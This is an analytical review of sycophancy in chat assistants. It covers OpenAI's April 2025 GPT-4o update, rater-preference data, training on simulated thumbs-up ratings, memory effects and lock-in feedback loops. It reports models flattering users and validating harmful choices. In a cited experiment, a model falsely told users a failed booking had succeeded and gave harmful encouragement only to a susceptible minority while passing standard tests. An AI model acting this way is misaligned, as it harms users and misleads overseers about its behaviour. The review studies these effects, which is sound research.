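Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she is about to quit her job to sell candles. Reply A asks how long her savings would last, and reply B congratulates her on her courage. The main reward is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, while the thumbs-up score is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. If the thumbs-up score has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.3w for A and 0.8 + 0.7w for B, so B scores higher when w exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.4, A leads by 1.12 to 1.08, and at 0.6, B leads by 1.22 to 1.18.

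Several small changes can together have the same effect. At a weight of 0.3, thumbs-up gives B an extra 0.12, and another change might favour B by 0.1. Neither is enough to close the gap of 0.2, so a developer who tested each change separately would find that A still won. With both changes, B would win by 0.02.

### The update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

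Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

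OpenAI therefore blamed the thumbs-up signal only in part. Neither post reports retraining the model without that signal, which would have shown how much it contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second post to mean that the company had never before added a reward based on thumbs data, and he called any use of such data risky. But the first post describes thumbs feedback as one of the ways OpenAI normally trains its models, so the update may have introduced a separate reward based on ratings rather than the use of ratings.

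### What OpenAI's tests missed

The results of OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests it required before a release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

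OpenAI's trials with users rely on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs-up rates are a poor check on a model trained to earn thumbs-up, because flattery that earns them in training will also earn them in the trials. YouTube had the same problem when it judged changes to its ranker by engagement.

Usage can also shape an assistant without being a training signal. If a company tries several versions and keeps the one people use most, it selects for whatever brings them back, which is the kind of selection Krueger and colleagues simulated. OpenAI does not describe usage or retention as a reward signal in either post. But at least one smaller developer, the companion-chatbot company Chai Research, trained a reward model on signals from users' conversations and used it to choose replies that would keep people chatting (Irvine and colleagues, 2023).

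After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, because a person who returns every day may be getting good advice or may enjoy hearing that she is right.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people favor sycophantic replies when rating them. Most of the researchers were at Meta, which has its own chat assistant. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They used three public datasets of people's choices between replies. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted between replies that usually came from different models. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five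 countries, collected to study differences in values. An AI grader scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how far it agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

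In HH-RLHF, when the two replies differed in agreement, people chose the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on that difference alone would score the more agreeable reply about 0.35 higher. That could decide between replies of similar quality but would not outweigh a large difference in quality.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach assistants to flatter, partly because many of the gaps appeared where agreement was appropriate. Their results are less reassuring for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the gap was −2.3 points in Community Alignment and +3.4 in HH-RLHF, but +23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's gap for valid factual claims was smaller, at +14.2. Chatbot Arena is also the closest of the three datasets to a chat product, because its voters judge answers to their own questions.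 None of the datasets contains thumbs-up clicks, so they are only indirect evidence about the signal that OpenAI added.

Sycophancy can also arise without users' ratings. Developers sometimes have another AI model grade responses during training, following written instructions. The Meta team trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with matching grading instructions that either emphasized values such as supportiveness or played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained with the emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the others. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

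### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains repeatedly on users' ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round it talked to simulated users, mostly played by another copy of the same model, who rated the conversations. They then trained it to produce more of what got a thumbs-up and less of what got a thumbs-down, and used the new version in the next round.

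They tried four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting points. In the first set of experiments, every simulated user was willing to reward bad behaviour, and the model developed harmful habits within a few rounds:

- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to use drugs, steal or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told people that their booking had succeeded.
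- When people were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view the user's question implied.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that most gave good ratings only to good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one test, the same model gave opposite kinds of reply to two conversation openings that differed only in the person's character traits.

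A hypothetical example shows why training on ratings would teach a model to treat such a small group differently. Suppose an encouraging reply gets a thumbs-up from 90 per cent of susceptible users and 10 per cent of the rest, while a cautious reply gets one from 20 per cent of susceptible users and 80 per cent of the rest. If 2 in every 100 users are susceptible, caution for everyone gets 78.8 thumbs-up per 100 conversations, and encouragement for everyone gets 11.6. Encouraging only the susceptible users and being cautious with the rest gets 80.2. The gain over caution for everyone is 1.4 points, but training would still favour it in a model that can tell the two groups apart, and a developer who watched the average would see a slight improvement.

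Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The remedies were also unreliable. Adding safety examples improved test scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another AI model classified as harmful helped in some settings. In the booking conversations it stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model began to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

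The experiment is good evidence that this training method can find and exploit a susceptible minority. It can't show how large that minority is among real users, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users gave ratings. They concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, since users who took the harmful action always had a good experience afterwards. The model also needed some information about each user to tell who was susceptible. When developers pay people to compare replies, the model usually knows nothing about the judge, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most judges share. Training on ratings from a product's own users lacks that protection, particularly if the assistant remembers past conversations.

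Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated user tampering, in which a recommender changes users' tastes to earn more clicks later. Williams and colleagues mostly rewarded the model for one or two replies, and it exploited weaknesses that users already had. When they tried training over as many as ten turns, the training became unstable and the model did not become clearly more harmful.

### What agreeable replies do to people

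Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on 2,000 Reddit forum posts for which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

They also report that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because their charts label each model with its difference from the human rate, which was 39 per cent for general advice. If so, the models affirmed users nearly 90 per cent of the time when giving general advice.

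These rates leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly declined to affirm the user, which made up most of the replies. For a typical model, 1,432 of 6,560 replies to statements about harmful actions were explicit enough to count. The models endorsed the actions in 47 per cent of these, or about one in ten of all replies. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports similar results when implicit affirmation is also counted.

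The researchers then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a disapproving assistant over eight turns. The table shows how much the agreeable replies changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the disapproving ones.

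| Experiment in Cheng and colleagues | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but a one-point shift on a seven-point scale after a single conversation is still substantial. Neither the tone of the reply nor telling people that an AI had written it made a detectable difference to these outcomes. Half of the participants who read agreeable replies apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who read disapproving replies.

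As with feeds, the choice of comparison affects what the results show. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Their experiments therefore measure the difference between the effects of praise and disapproval. Some of that difference may arise because disapproving replies made people more willing to apologize than they would have been with no advice. The results are still useful to developers, who have to choose how often their assistants disagree, but they are weaker evidence that an agreeable assistant leaves people worse off than having no assistant.

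Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and trusted their source more, and in the first and third experiments they were about 13 per cent more inclined to return with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured stated intentions, not whether anyone came back. If people do return more often, replacing thumbs-up clicks with retention as the training signal would not remove the incentive to flatter.

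The participants answered immediately after reading or chatting, so the experiments do not show how long the change lasted. Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026). Testing that would require a longer study comparing people who regularly take such advice with people who do not.

### Memory and personal profiles

An assistant can also adapt to one person without retraining, because many products store facts about the user and add them to later prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of this in 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite sycophantic agreement, each matched to one of 953 invented people. When they put a profile of that person directly before the message, the models agreed inappropriately 6.97 percentage points more often.

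Earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when it came from a different person, while long passages of unrelated analytical text lowered it slightly. This suggests that personal talk generally encourages agreement, in addition to any effect of knowing the user's views. But the researchers gave each model a prepared context and recorded one reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreement grows as a real person uses an assistant for months.

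The way an assistant stores memories also seems to affect how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found that models were more sycophantic when they used stored memories than when they read the earlier conversation. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. One plausible reason is that a summary keeps the user's claims and drops the assistant's objections. If a man complains that his sister is selfish and the assistant gives him reasons to doubt it, the stored note may say only that his sister is selfish. The researchers proposed keeping the assistant's side of the conversation in memory, which fits this explanation.

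Personalization increased sycophancy in most of the tests, but not all. In experiments reported in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models generally agreed more when they had memory profiles. Llama 4 Scout did not, possibly because it wrote poor profiles. Adding context about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either.

### Asking questions that invite agreement

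Users can narrow their own information even when the assistant doesn't flatter them. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao asked 115 people to research a controversial subject, such as universal health care, and then write a short essay. They randomly gave each person a conventional search engine, a conversational assistant, or a conversational assistant that cited its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

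People who used the conversational systems asked more one-sided questions. Since the documents were the same, the difference must come from how people search or how the systems present results. In a second experiment, researchers gave 213 people deliberately biased assistants, and an assistant that shared the user's view made the questions even more one-sided.

This is closest to what this report calls consumption narrowing, because the measure was what people looked for. There was no training loop, since the assistants did not learn from the questions. The first experiment was also too small to reveal much about opinions. With about 38 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.65 standard deviations or larger, by the usual rule of thumb. That is more than five times the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

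### The loop over many rounds

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if assistants learn from users who have already learned from assistants. In its mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps receiving her own evidence, which is noisy but right on average. Users report their beliefs to the assistant, which combines them and tells everyone the result. Each user then adds that result to her own evidence.

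The trouble is double counting. A user treats the assistant's answer as independent confirmation, although her own opinion is already part of it. The assistant then treats her increased confidence as new information. Let λ₁ be the weight that the assistant gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the assistant's, where 1 means taking it at face value. One trip from the users to the assistant and back multiplies existing confidence by

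(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is greater than 1, confidence in old opinions grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives only at a steady rate and can't outweigh them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the truth, but that it does if the product is 1 or less. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

That threshold looks easy to reach because the assistant adds up the users' opinions as if they were separate pieces of evidence. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so the group could lock in a false belief only if users gave the assistant's confidence more than full weight. A reward model seems closer to an average, since the gap between its scores for two replies settles at the same value whether 70 out of 100 people prefer one or 7,000 out of 10,000 do. Qiu and colleagues accept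 that people trust a large group less per member, and that fact-checking and other outside information would pull users back towards the truth.

They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including population decline. After 200 rounds, their opinions had bunched near one end of the scale on all four. As in the shopping simulation by Yang and colleagues, one model played every user, so any bias in that model would push them all the same way. The simulated people also received no new evidence between rounds that could have corrected their opinions.

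The team's evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a record of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The team measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should fall faster after the website switches to a newer model trained on more recent human data.

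The trend turned downwards at all three switches that could be studied, although the results for the last one were weaker on some measures. Over the whole period, variety on those subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. For the most active 1 per cent of users, the estimated effect of a new version was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and there is reason for caution. A new model version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data, and people may ask different things of a model that is better at some tasks. The measure also covers what people wrote about, which can change even if their beliefs don't.

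### Which findings carry over from recommenders

A recommender chooses from items that other people made, while an assistant writes its own replies. Researchers who study feeds can count how many posts come from like-minded sources, or measure how varied a user's viewing is. An assistant has no fixed set of items to count, and it can give a balanced or a one-sided answer to the same question on different days. Estimates of narrowing from Spotify or YouTube therefore don't show how much an assistant narrows the views that people hear. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the replies themselves.

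The feedback loop is also slower for chat assistants. YouTube's 2018 recommender received new data within 24 hours, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its release. Because each update draws on pooled ratings and reaches everyone, the more likely result is homogenization, with many people getting the same kind of answer. Memory can have the opposite effect by giving each person an assistant that reflects their own views. Qiu and colleagues note that personalization would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

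Misleading signals are a problem for chat assistants as well as recommender systems. Test users gave GPT-4o good ratings even though it behaved in ways that OpenAI soon judged harmful. Exploration is also valuable for both. An assistant that rarely disagrees collects few ratings of good disagreement, much as a ranker learns little about videos it seldom shows. Developers can reduce this problem by paying people to compare a wider range of replies, which a video platform cannot do for every video.

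Training an assistant on ratings could also change who rates it, which would reinforce the effect of the training. Suppose half of an assistant's 100 raters like flattery. If an update makes it more flattering, and 45 of them stay but only 30 of the others do, 60 per cent of the remaining raters will like flattery, and the next update will be trained on their ratings. Krueger and colleagues produced a shift of this kind among simulated news readers, but for assistants it remains a conjecture.

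Stored memories could also preserve a sycophantic model's influence after its developer withdraws it. Notes that the model wrote about a user could still shape its successor's replies unless the developer deletes them. Similarly, people who turned off X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to.

Meta's null results on polarization are a poor guide to how chat assistants affect people. Its experiments changed the mix of posts in feeds where only a small share was political, whereas an assistant responds directly to a person's own situation. Cheng and colleagues found large effects on how people judged their own quarrels, but they did not test political attitudes, and they measured effects within minutes, whereas Meta's team measured them after weeks.

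Researchers have separately studied parts of the feedback loop between assistants and users: what raters prefer, what training on simulated ratings produces, how profiles affect replies, and how agreeable replies affect people. None followed the same real users through successive updates to see whether changed users gave different ratings and whether those ratings changed the next model. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such a test because they can randomly assign versions and track conversations over time. Outsiders could use a browser extension that alters an assistant's replies, as Piccardi's team did with posts on X, but that would test only the assistant's effect on users.
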